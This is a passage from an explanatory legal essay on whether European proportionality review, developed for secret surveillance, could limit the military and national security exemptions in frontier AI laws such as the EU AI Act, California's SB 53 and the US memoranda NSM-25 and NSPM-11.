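# Can proportionality review limit national security exemptions in frontier AI regulation?

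## What is proportionality review, and why might it matter for military AI?

Courts use proportionality review to decide whether a state may limit a person's right. Judges ask whether the state pursues a legitimate aim, whether its measure helps to achieve that aim, whether a less restrictive measure would work as well, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm to the right. European courts have applied this test to secret surveillance for decades, even when governments invoked national security.

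Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly do not cover military and national security uses. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers companies and public bodies that build, sell or use AI, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A clause like this, which excludes a whole field of activity from a law, is a security exemption. Whether judges could limit such exemptions with the proportionality test they developed for surveillance depends on what the test requires and what conditions must be met before they can apply it.

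### The four stages

Proportionality review starts once a claimant has shown that a government measure limits a right. *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism* (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008) describes four steps. The court checks that the constitution allows the state to pursue its stated purpose (legitimate aim), that the measure is rationally connected to that purpose (suitability), and that it limits the right no more than the purpose requires (necessity). It then weighs the measure's benefits against the harm to the right (balancing). A measure that fails any step is unlawful. Some courts, including the EU's, normally count only three steps, leaving out legitimate aim.

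*Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, by the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, gives the standard theoretical account and illustrates it with decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The suitability test is easy to pass. One law that failed it required people who wanted only a falconry licence to pass a shooting examination, which did nothing for the proper practice of falconry. Far more laws fail the necessity test. The German state banned puffed-rice Easter rabbits to protect shoppers who might mistake them for chocolate, and the Court struck down the ban because a label would have protected shoppers equally well. A government can answer this kind of objection by showing that the milder measure would work less well.

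For balancing, Alexy's rule is that the more a measure harms a right, the more important its aim must be. He grades both sides as light, moderate or serious and, in one version, gives those grades the values 1, 2 and 4. The weight of the right against the aim is then a fraction:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

I₁ is the severity of the harm to the right, A₁ the importance of that right in the abstract, and R₁ the reliability of the evidence for the harm. The denominator holds the same three quantities for the aim. If the result is above 1, the right prevails. If it is below 1, the aim does, and if it is exactly 1, the legislature may choose. The numbers stand for judgements that lawyers still have to argue for, and Petersen, in *Alexy and the “German” Model of Proportionality*, finds that the theory matches the German Court's practice only in part. The formula is still useful because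 it shows explicitly that weak evidence reduces the weight of either side's case.

The test grew out of German police law. A Prussian statute of 1794 allowed the police to take "the necessary measures" for public order, and by the 1880s administrative judges were treating "necessary" as a limit. Stone Sweet and Mathews recount an 1886 ruling that police could not make a landowner remove a post from the edge of his property on safety grounds, because lighting it after dark would protect the public. The Federal Constitutional Court separated necessity from balancing in a 1958 case about pharmacies. Courts in Canada, South Africa, Israel and most of Europe later adopted the method, as did the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights. The United States is a partial exception, although its Supreme Court's "strict scrutiny" includes a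 similar search for less restrictive means.

Some critics of proportionality review fear that judges will defer to governments and balance rights away, while others fear that judges will end up making policy. Stone Sweet and Mathews reply that the procedure does not produce outcomes by itself. That is fair, but it also means that a court can go through all four stages and still uphold almost any measure.

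### Everyone's location data for a year

Suppose that, to prevent terrorist attacks, a state orders phone companies to keep every customer's location data for a year, such as which masts their phone connected to. A customer whom nobody suspects of anything challenges the order in court. She can immediately show that it limits a right, because storing the data interferes with her privacy even before any officer looks at it.

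Preventing attacks is a legitimate aim. The order is also suitable, since old location records can help investigators trace an attacker's movements and find accomplices before they strike again.

Necessity is harder for the government to show because it has less intrusive options. It could store data only from areas around likely targets, only for suspects, or for three months instead of twelve. It could also order companies to preserve the data they hold as soon as an attack occurs. The government will answer that it cannot identify the next attacker in advance, so targeted storage would miss him. That answer has some force, but it is a factual claim, and the judges can ask how often investigators needed ten-month-old records about someone who was not a suspect when they were created. If the government cannot cite such cases, the twelve-month period will be hard to justify, even if the court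 allows some general storage.

In the balancing stage, the intrusion is serious (4) because a year of movements reveals visits to clinics, churches and lovers. The aim is also serious (4). If the abstract weights are equal and the evidence on both sides is equally good, the fraction is 4 ÷ 4 = 1 and the state may go ahead. If the evidence that the scheme prevents attacks is only half as reliable as the evidence of intrusion, the fraction is 4 ÷ 2 = 2 and the customer wins. Governments can nearly always claim the top grade for national security, so cases of this kind tend to depend on the evidence.

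In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, annulled a law much like this one. The law was an EU directive that made companies store traffic and location data for between six months and two years to fight serious crime (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025, *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks*). It failed the necessity test because it did not limit storage by person, place or time, set no proper limits on who could use the data, and did not vary the storage period with the kind of data.

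The same court ruled on storage for national security in 2020. According to the CJEU's summary of the judgments, *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020), states may not impose general storage as a standing precaution. They may order it when they face a serious threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable, for no longer than strictly necessary, and subject to review by a court or an independent body with binding powers. The invented law would therefore fail as it stands, but the government could keep much of it by tying each order to a threat, a time limit and a reviewer. "Strictly necessary" is the more demanding version of the necessity stage, which European courts apply to secret surveillance and mass data storage.

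How a state builds a system can also change the result of proportionality review. In the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, proposed that general storage might be acceptable under strict conditions if technical arrangements keep categories of data so separate that nobody can combine them into a picture of someone's private life. He found no such separation in the Belgian law before him and concluded that it went too far. His September 2026 opinion does not bind the judges, who had not yet ruled when he delivered it.

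### Limitation and exemption

In each of these cases the state was limiting a right that still applied. Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, writes in *Proper purpose* (2012), "Legality does not equal legitimacy." Under this principle, the state must justify a limitation even when it has legal authority for it.

A security exemption works differently from a limitation. Imagine a privacy law that requires phone companies to erase location data after a week. Parliament could let the security service order a company to keep particular data longer where national security requires it. The duty to erase would remain, each order would be a limitation, and a judge could ask the service why it needed the data. Parliament could instead exempt data that companies hold for national security purposes. Companies would then have no duty under that law to erase such data, and a customer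 who sued under it would lose before a judge considered whether keeping the data was necessary.

In the 2020 cases, several states argued that the EU's directive on electronic privacy did not apply to their storage laws because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states alone. The CJEU held that laws imposing duties on phone companies fell within the directive, so the states had to justify them as limitations. The AI Act is much more explicit. Under the amended text set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act "does not apply" to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

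An exemption from one law leaves other laws in place. If a military AI system invades someone's privacy, they can still rely on the constitution or the European Convention on Human Rights. But the exemption removes the duties the statute would have created and the regulator who would have enforced them.

### Frontier AI and its safety rules

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train these models on very large amounts of text, images and computer code, and customers use them for tasks as different as drafting letters and finding flaws in software. The AI Act classifies the most capable as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across society.

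According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, the Act gives providers of these models four main duties. They must test their models for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The EU postponed some other parts of the Act in July 2026, but the law firm Steptoe notes that the duties on general-purpose models stayed in force. California was the first American state to legislate specifically on frontier AI safety. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the state's law requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, and that the state sets up channels for reporting critical incidents.

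Most of these duties fall on the company that develops a model, which the AI Act calls the "provider". The Act calls a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority the "deployer". An intelligence service that runs a model over intercepted messages is a state body invading a person's privacy, and courts know how to handle such a case. When a company trains the model, there may be no victim yet, only a danger that the model will help someone attack a power grid or that thieves will copy it. Safety rules exist largely to deal with danger at this early stage, when rights are hardest to plead.

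### The same questions for a military exemption

A law might require AI developers to assess, test and secure their models but exempt models they build for the armed forces. Before applying the four stages of proportionality review, a judge would ask the claimant which of her rights the exemption limits.

A woman whose messages an army's system has searched can invoke her privacy, but her complaint is about the search, and she could bring it even if the safety law had no exception. A man who fears that a poorly secured military model will leak and cause a disaster is complaining about the exception itself. But everyone else in the country shares his fear, and nobody owed him a safety test before the law existed, so it is hard to say what he lost because of the exception. To get further, he would have to argue that the state has a duty to protect him, which is a different kind of claim.

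If a court did hear his case, the government could easily show a legitimate aim. Suitability would be more contestable than with the phone data. An exemption can help the armed forces by keeping secrets out of civilian hands and saving time, but it can also harm them if an untested model fails or leaks. The government would probably still pass, because the measure only has to help to some degree.

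The main dispute would be over necessity, since a state might keep the duties and have inspectors with security clearance enforce them. According to Stone Sweet and Mathews, the German jurist Peter Lerche observed in 1961 that a state can present any measure as necessary if it defines the purpose broadly enough. "National security" is a very broad purpose. "Keeping the range of this system secret from an enemy" is much narrower, and it would not justify barring everyone from checking whether the developer tested the system.

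Judges would lack evidence for balancing. To assess how serious the danger is, they would need the risk assessments and incident reports that the exemption excuses developers from producing.

### Proportionality in the law of war

Military lawyers also use the word "proportionality" for a different rule. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. A commander applies this rule before striking a particular target. The rule allows attacks that may kill civilians but limits how many. Proportionality review, by contrast, starts from a person's right against the state, and a court carries it out, usually after the state has acted. The court also considers whether the state could have used milder means, which the law of war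 covers under a separate duty to take precautions that spare civilians.

The two kinds of proportionality are easy to confuse in debates on military AI because the EU uses international law to justify its exemption. *Recital 24* of the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) defends the exclusion of military and defence systems partly on the ground that public international law already governs defence policy. This is a serious argument for a system that selects targets, because the rule on excessive civilian harm applies whether a human or a machine proposed the strike, and the Protocol also obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The argument is much weaker for a general-purpose model that drafts intelligence reports. The law of war does not apply when a security service uses AI to watch its own population in peacetime, and the closest rules judges have are in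 the case law on secret surveillance.

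## Which AI safety rules exempt military and intelligence work?

The EU's AI Act has the best-known security exemption. South Korea's AI law has a similar clause, a Council of Europe treaty has two such clauses, and California's frontier AI law makes narrower allowances for the US federal government. Congress has not passed a general AI safety statute, so American military and intelligence agencies follow rules that the president writes and can withdraw.

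### The EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, as quoted by Osborne Clarke, exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Exempt systems are free from all the Act's duties and bans, including its ban on most live facial recognition by police in public places. Under the same article, the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. The exemption also covers systems that are not marketed in the EU if their output is used there only for these purposes, so a defence ministry can buy analysis from a system run outside the EU without bringing that system under the Act.

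The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", so a private contractor gets the same treatment as a ministry. The word "exclusively" narrows it, and Recital 24 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers systems with several uses. If a company builds an image-recognition system for an air force and only the air force uses it, neither has obligations under the Act. If the police temporarily use the system to look for a suspect, the Act applies to that use and the police must make the system comply. If the company sells the system to both the air force and civilian airports from the start, it must meet the provider's duties, although the air force's own use stays exempt. If the company designed the system for airports and the air force adapts it later, the military use is also exempt.

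Whether the Act applies depends on the purpose of each sale or use. A company that sells one AI assistant to both the public and the army must still comply, but a version that it sells only to the army is exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption covers the general-purpose model inside that version, because Article 2(3) mentions only "systems".

Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, doubts that many companies will use the exemption. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), she argues that a supplier with both civilian and national security customers would have to develop one system that complies with the Act and another that does not, and that the second might not be profitable. Her argument is plausible for a small market but less convincing for frontier AI, where governments have large budgets and adapting an existing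 model costs far less than training a new one.

The Act does not replace the duties it removes. For defence, the recital relies on international law, and for national security it relies on the member states' sole responsibility under the EU treaties and on their own national rules. But the Act does not require any state to have such rules. The Slovenian group Danes je nov dan, writing in EDRi's *The AI Act isn’t enough* (2025), asked its government to fill the gap with a protocol on AI in national security and a public register that would include the security services' systems. EU data protection law still applies alongside the Act, but it has its own national security exclusion, which the courts have limited.

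The EU attached no safeguard condition to the exemption for military and security uses in Article 2(3), though other paragraphs of the article show that it could have. Paragraph 4 exempts foreign authorities that use AI in police and judicial cooperation with the EU, but only if their country provides adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. Paragraph 13, which the EU added in 2026, lets the Commission relax some requirements for AI in regulated products only where other EU law protects people at least as well.

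Deleting paragraph 3 would not bring every military model under the Act, because paragraph 8 excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. This exclusion applies to both civilian and military developers.

The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, which rewrote paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and added paragraph 13. The regulation did not change the exemption in paragraph 3, which the EU adopted in 2024.

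### How member states secured the clause

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 excluded only AI "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". An exclusion for national security first appeared that November, when Slovenia chaired the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments negotiate laws. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a progress report on the talks, describes the addition as clarifying the law's scope and justifies it on the grounds that national security is solely the member states' responsibility.

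Vogiatzoglou traces the phrase "regardless of the type of entity" in the AI Act's national security exemption to the member states' dislike of a 2020 CJEU ruling. The court had held that EU law still applies to duties imposed on phone companies for national security. In 2021 the member states responded by trying to write an exemption for both public and private bodies into a proposed regulation on electronic privacy. That regulation stalled, and almost the same words went into the AI Act.

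Civil society groups objected early to the exemptions. *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a position paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law that several digital rights organisations endorsed, argued that nobody can reliably tell in advance that a technology will serve only national security. Its example was Pegasus, phone spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sold for security purposes and that governments allegedly also used in ordinary law enforcement. The paper also objected that the draft did not define "military purposes", so it was unclear whether facial recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission would count. Finally, it argued that the Act leaves states free to set their own security policy because it regulates products and mainly requires them to be accurate, robust and secure.

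ECNL wanted any national security exemption to depend on strict necessity and proportionality. Its draft article was weaker than its explanation because the article provided only that such exemptions would leave other EU law in force. But the paper set out the central idea of a proportionality-based limit three years before the Act became law.

Several EU governments wanted the regulation to exclude security and defence. According to leaked minutes of ambassadors' meetings cited in Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (2025), the French representative insisted on 18 November 2022 that this exclusion "must be maintained at all costs". Eight other governments, including those of Italy, Sweden and Hungary, later backed France. The ambassadors settled the Council's negotiating position on 18 November, and ministers adopted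 it unanimously on 6 December. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributed the exemptions to the wishes of "a number of Member States".

The European Parliament would not accept the wording, and by October 2023 Spain, which held the Council presidency, was looking for a compromise. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a paper for the ambassadors, suggested two alternatives. The Act could simply state that it was "without prejudice" to member states' competences in defence and national security, in line with EU law. Or it could keep the defence exclusion and use more flexible wording for national security, perhaps with a reference to CJEU case law in the preamble.

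In a Council of the European Union note of 24 November, Spain reported that Parliament appeared to have "no flexibility" on the Council's text. Spain proposed a variant of the split, in which one passage would protect member states' powers over national security and another would exclude military and defence activities outright.

The final Act kept the two passages but put national security in both. It protects the states' powers and also excludes AI systems used exclusively for national security. The governments got more than their own chair had suggested asking for two weeks before the final talks. "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it," an anonymous source in Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues. A clause that only protects national powers leaves room to ask whether a particular duty interferes with them, while an outright exclusion does not.

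Their article relies partly on unnamed sources, but the Council's papers confirm the sequence of drafts. The papers also show that the governments had a reason besides wanting to act without restriction. According to the November note, it was imperative to spell out the exception because doubts might persist about what it covered. A vague clause would have left companies and security services unsure which rules applied to them.

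Experts disagree about how much governments gained from the exemptions. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer whom Maggiore and colleagues interviewed, expects them to have little practical effect because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that national oversight usually begins only after a violation. Her objection is especially strong for safety rules, because they are meant to prevent harm.

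### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and binds only the parties that have ratified it. Those parties must make sure that AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

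Under Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests. The exemption is optional, so a government may still choose to apply the treaty to its intelligence services. It is also conditional on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's own democratic institutions. A government that uses the exemption therefore still has its human rights obligations.

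Article 3(4) excludes all matters relating to national defence from the treaty, without any condition. International law still binds armies, but the treaty adds no further obligations.

Vogiatzoglou finds the AI treaty's national security clause hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council of Europe's founding human rights treaty, has no such exclusion. The clause's condition that states respect human rights softens the conflict but adds little protection, since a European state that has accepted the Convention must obey it whether or not the AI treaty says so. The condition does expressly state that a state cannot treat the exemption as permission to violate rights, which Article 2(3) of the AI Act does not.

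### South Korea and the American states

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to manage the risks of the largest AI systems and sets further rules for AI in sensitive fields such as health care. The Act exempts AI that serves only national defence or national security and that a presidential decree specifies, and it requires nothing in return. The word "only" limits the exemption as "exclusively" does in the EU's text, but the executive decides which systems qualify. That makes the boundary clearer for companies, though it also lets the government, which benefits from the exemption, set its limits.

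*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no developer of the most capable models. It found no binding duty outside the EU for model developers to evaluate their models. Only 22 percent of all the provisions it mapped were binding law. In most of these places, removing a military exemption would do little for the public, because even civilian developers have few duties.

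California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only the largest training runs pass. It has no general exclusion for military AI, but several provisions accommodate the federal government. The most important is the definition of "catastrophic risk", the danger of mass casualties or very large losses that developers must plan for. This definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A developer must therefore consider whether terrorists could use its model to build a weapon, but it need not treat the Pentagon's lawful use of the model as a catastrophic risk.

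SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, and developers may remove passages from their published safety documents to protect national security. For example, if an agency's contract forbade a company to report failures of a classified system, California's reporting duty would not apply to those failures. The company's other duties would remain, including publishing a general safety framework. The contract exemption is much narrower than the EU's because it removes a duty only where that duty actually conflicts with a particular contract. However, the contract may be secret, which makes the conflict hard for outsiders to check.

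New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. Like that law, it places duties on developers and does not regulate how the armed forces use a model. As of December 2026, the three main frontier AI proposals in Congress are the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills. They would create federal duties, but none has become law. Whether those duties would apply to military models depends on the text Congress passes, if any.

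### Washington's own rules for its agencies

Since October 2024 the White House has issued two sets of AI rules for American military and intelligence agencies. Both are presidential instructions to executive branch officials. The United States has no general AI safety statute, so neither set exempts agencies from one. Both apply in place of the rules for civilian agencies, which do not cover national security systems.

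President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024, together with a framework limiting how agencies could use AI. The framework banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights or removing human control from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. For uses it classed as high-impact, agencies had to follow minimum practices such as testing the system, assessing its risks and keeping trained people in charge.

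An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these minimum practices for a particular system. The officer had to explain in writing why following the practice would increase risks or seriously obstruct the agency's work, and report the waiver to superiors. This resembles the necessity stage of proportionality review, since the officer had to give reasons tied to a specific system for dropping a safeguard. But the officer worked for the agency that wanted the waiver, and no court or independent body had to approve it.

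President Donald Trump replaced NSM-25 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on 5 June 2026. The new memorandum orders agencies to speed up their use of AI and make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. AI systems must be reliable, robust and controllable, and agencies must test them. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Commanders and agency heads are accountable for compliance.

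Much of the memorandum concerns the companies that supply the models. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The rule followed a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic refused to lift contractual limits on the Pentagon's use of its model.

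NSPM-11 also allows waivers, but officials must use them to justify keeping a supplier that has resisted the government's terms, whereas under NSM-25 they had to justify removing a safeguard. An NSPM-11 waiver lets an agency keep working with a company that it would otherwise have to drop, for up to a year at a time, and the agency must report this to the White House within 30 days.

Supporters see the new memorandum as a way to manage the government's dependence on private companies. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), makes this case in an essay published alongside one by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). Nguyen argues that the government cannot build frontier models itself, so it must secure trustworthy ones through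 testing and contract terms. In his view, the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. He still wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law, because the memorandum does not settle who decides what is lawful.

Horowitz sees "more continuity than change" between Biden's and Trump's policies, since both hold human commanders responsible for AI, but he worries that the administration may not carry out the accountability it promises. Freedberg's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) describes a sweeping revision of the Biden-era guardrails, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

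The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, is more critical. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on protecting rights and offers nothing comparable to the 2024 framework. It also objects that the text refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", when the constitution protects many non-citizens too.

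The texts support EPIC on the first point. The public memorandum lists no high-impact uses and sets no minimum practices, and a ban on "unlawful" surveillance forbids only what the law already forbids. The principle of human responsibility survived, as Horowitz says, but a general principle gives an inspector much less to check than a list of banned uses does.

The memorandum did order more detailed rules. It gave officials 90 days, until early September 2026, to issue a policy on AI in national security systems that included reporting requirements and was as close to the civilian rules as appropriate. A classified annex was due on the same date, and methods for testing AI systems were due a month later. How much protection the new regime gives therefore depends heavily on these documents, and outsiders cannot read the classified annex.

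The Pentagon had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, which requires that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The law firm Crowell warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favoured a more modest revision of the definitions, because people do not agree on what an "autonomous weapon" is. The definition matters because a weapon that falls outside it also avoids the directive's special reviews.

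Nobody can sue to enforce NSPM-11 because its closing provisions state, as is standard in presidential memoranda, that it creates no right enforceable against the United States or its officials. Someone harmed by an AI system would have to rely on the Constitution or a statute, and an agency that ignored the memorandum would answer to the president.

Trump signed a separate testing order three days earlier, on 2 June 2026. According to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), it created a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models. NSPM-11, by contrast, gives orders to government agencies. Because companies may decline assessment, the testing order needs no military exemption, and it cannot make up for safety duties that an exemption removes.

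### The exemptions compared

| Type | Instrument | What it leaves out | What applies instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | International law, any national rules, and EU data protection law in part |
| Full exclusion | South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI used only for defence or national security, as a decree specifies | Nothing under the Act |
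| Full exclusion | Council of Europe convention, Article 3(4) | National defence | Existing international law |
| Conditional exclusion | Council of Europe convention, Article 3(2) | National security activities, if the state so chooses | Human rights law and respect for democratic institutions |
| Conditional exclusion | California's SB 53 | Risks from lawful federal activity, and duties that strictly conflict with a federal contract | The contract's terms, and the rest of the law |
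| Separate internal rules | NSM-25 (October 2024 to June 2026) | Not applicable | Banned uses, and minimum practices that agencies could waive |
| Separate internal rules | NSPM-11 (since June 2026) | Not applicable | Testing and command responsibility, with no right to sue |

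## What have European courts demanded of secret surveillance?

Two courts have made most of Europe's law on secret surveillance. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. A state may interfere with that right only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for an aim such as national security. The CJEU in Luxembourg applies the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, mainly to laws that make phone and internet companies store data about their customers. Judges in both courts accept that states need secret surveillance, but they differ over how much of it a state may direct at people not suspected of wrongdoing.

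### The Strasbourg test before 2021

The case law begins with *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), in which five German lawyers challenged a law that let the security services open letters and tap phones without telling the people concerned. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the law, but held that such powers are tolerable under the European Convention on Human Rights only as far as they are "strictly necessary for safeguarding the democratic institutions".

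German law met that standard because it limited who could come under surveillance and when. Officials needed factual grounds to suspect someone of particular serious offences, and had to show that other methods of investigation were unlikely to succeed. Each order lapsed after three months unless renewed, and a commission reviewed the orders. The judges would have preferred a court to do this, but they accepted the commission because it was independent of the officials who carried out the surveillance.

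The applicants in *Klass* could not find out whether anyone had listened to them, so the judges examined the whole surveillance system instead of an individual case, and later judgments kept this approach. People who do not know they are under surveillance cannot complain about it, so the law has to protect them in advance. In *Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984), Britain lost because its rules on police phone tapping were too obscure for anyone to tell how much discretion the police had.

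Over the next two decades the European Court of Human Rights settled on six matters that a state must regulate in its law before it intercepts communications, and it restated them in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). The law must define the offences that justify interception, the categories of people whose communications officials may intercept, and the maximum duration of interception. It must also set out how officials examine, use and store the material, what precautions they take before sharing it, and when they must erase it.

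*Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006) applied the six safeguards to surveillance that did not start from a suspect. Germany's foreign intelligence service scanned international phone traffic for keywords, and a journalist complained that this exposed her sources. The judges dismissed the complaint as manifestly ill-founded because German law regulated all six matters. Britain lost a similar case, *Liberty and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2008), over a military facility that captured phone traffic between Britain and Ireland in the 1990s. British officials had rules for searching and storing the calls but kept the rules secret.

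Two later cases put much more weight on suspicion against an individual. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), phone companies had to install equipment that gave the security service direct access to all mobile calls. Russian law required a court's permission to intercept calls, but the judges did not see the evidence behind the requests, and the equipment let officers listen without showing anyone the permission. The European Court of Human Rights held that whoever authorises interception must be able to check that there is a reasonable suspicion against the person concerned.

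*Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016) concerned a Hungarian law that let a government minister authorise anti-terrorist surveillance of practically anyone. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation. It held that secret surveillance must be strictly necessary, both as a general matter to safeguard democratic institutions and to obtain vital intelligence in an individual operation.

*Weber* had allowed a state to search large volumes of messages without a suspect, but by 2016 *Zakharov* and *Szabó* had suggested that every search needed one. In 2018, smaller panels of the Court accepted bulk interception in cases against Sweden and Britain. Rusinova, in *A European Perspective on Privacy and Mass Surveillance at the Crossroads*, examined whether this followed from the earlier case law and hoped that the Grand Chamber, the Court's largest panel, would look at the question again.

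### Bulk interception in Britain and Sweden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the American National Security Agency, revealed that the British agency GCHQ was collecting huge quantities of messages from internet cables. Journalists and campaign groups, including Big Brother Watch, brought cases against Britain at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Centrum för rättvisa, a foundation that corresponded daily on sensitive matters, brought a case against Sweden because it feared that the country's signals intelligence agency, the FRA, was reading its messages. The court's Grand Chamber ruled on the British and Swedish cases on 25 May 2021.

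Bulk interception has four stages. An agency first copies the traffic on chosen cables or other channels, known in the judgments as "bearers". Computers then filter the traffic with search terms ("selectors") and discard most of what does not match. A selector tied to one person, such as an email address, is a "strong selector". Analysts then read some of the remaining messages. Finally, the agency stores the results, writes reports and may share them with other governments. The judges held that the intrusion into privacy grows at each stage, so the need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst looks at a particular person's messages.

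They gave states wide discretion over whether to use bulk interception at all, and less over how to run it. For bulk interception, they also dropped two requirements that came from the cases on targeted tapping. A state need not list the offences that justify interception or have reasonable suspicion against anyone, because the purpose is to discover unknown threats before a crime occurs.

In return the judges required "end-to-end safeguards". Officials must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage. A body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the start, and independent bodies must supervise it while it runs and review it afterwards. The judges then tested each country's law against eight criteria.

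| What national law must define | Britain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for bulk interception | Broad, but acceptable with strong safeguards elsewhere | Clear: eight purposes in the statute |
| Circumstances in which officials may intercept someone's messages | Clear enough | Clear enough |
| Procedure for authorisation | Failed: a minister signed the warrants | Passed: a special court decided |
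| Procedure for selecting, examining and using material | Failed in part: weak control of selectors | Passed |
| Precautions when sharing material | Passed | Failed: no duty to weigh privacy |
| Limits on duration and storage, and rules on deletion | Passed | Passed overall, with a gap in the deletion rules |
| Independent supervision | Passed | Passed |
| Independent review afterwards | Passed | Failed: no reasoned decisions, and a conflict of roles |

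The judges faulted British law for how it let officials choose whose messages to examine. Under a statute from 2000, a government minister issued each bulk warrant. Agency staff checked the application first, which the judges called valuable, but nobody independent of the government approved it. The application did not even have to state the categories of search terms (selectors). An analyst could search for one person's email address without a colleague's approval, after choosing a reason from a drop-down menu and typing an explanation. The minister also signed a certificate meant to limit what analysts could read, but it used descriptions as broad as "material providing intelligence on terrorism".

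The British government argued that naming selectors in a warrant would seriously reduce the effectiveness of bulk interception. The judges accepted this for individual selectors, which are numerous and change often, but not for categories of selectors. They noted that Sweden allowed officials to approve categories in advance, which served as evidence that Britain could manage with a stricter rule.

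The judges praised other parts of the British system. An independent commissioner, who had to be a former senior judge, examined 970 warrants in 2016, equal to 61 percent of those in force at the end of that year. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court for surveillance complaints, heard anyone who suspected interception, saw secret documents and could cancel warrants. These safeguards did not make up for the missing controls at the start. The judges also found a violation of free expression because officials could search for a journalist's confidential material without approval from a judge or another independent decision-maker. By then, Parliament had replaced the 2000 statute with a law that required approval from a judge as well as a minister.

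Sweden had the controls at the start that Britain lacked. A Foreign Intelligence Court authorised each operation for at most six months, after hearing a lawyer or judge who represented the public's interest in privacy. An inspectorate carried out 102 inspections in eight years. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless found three shortcomings in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*:

- Swedish law had no general rule on destroying intercepted material that did not contain personal data.
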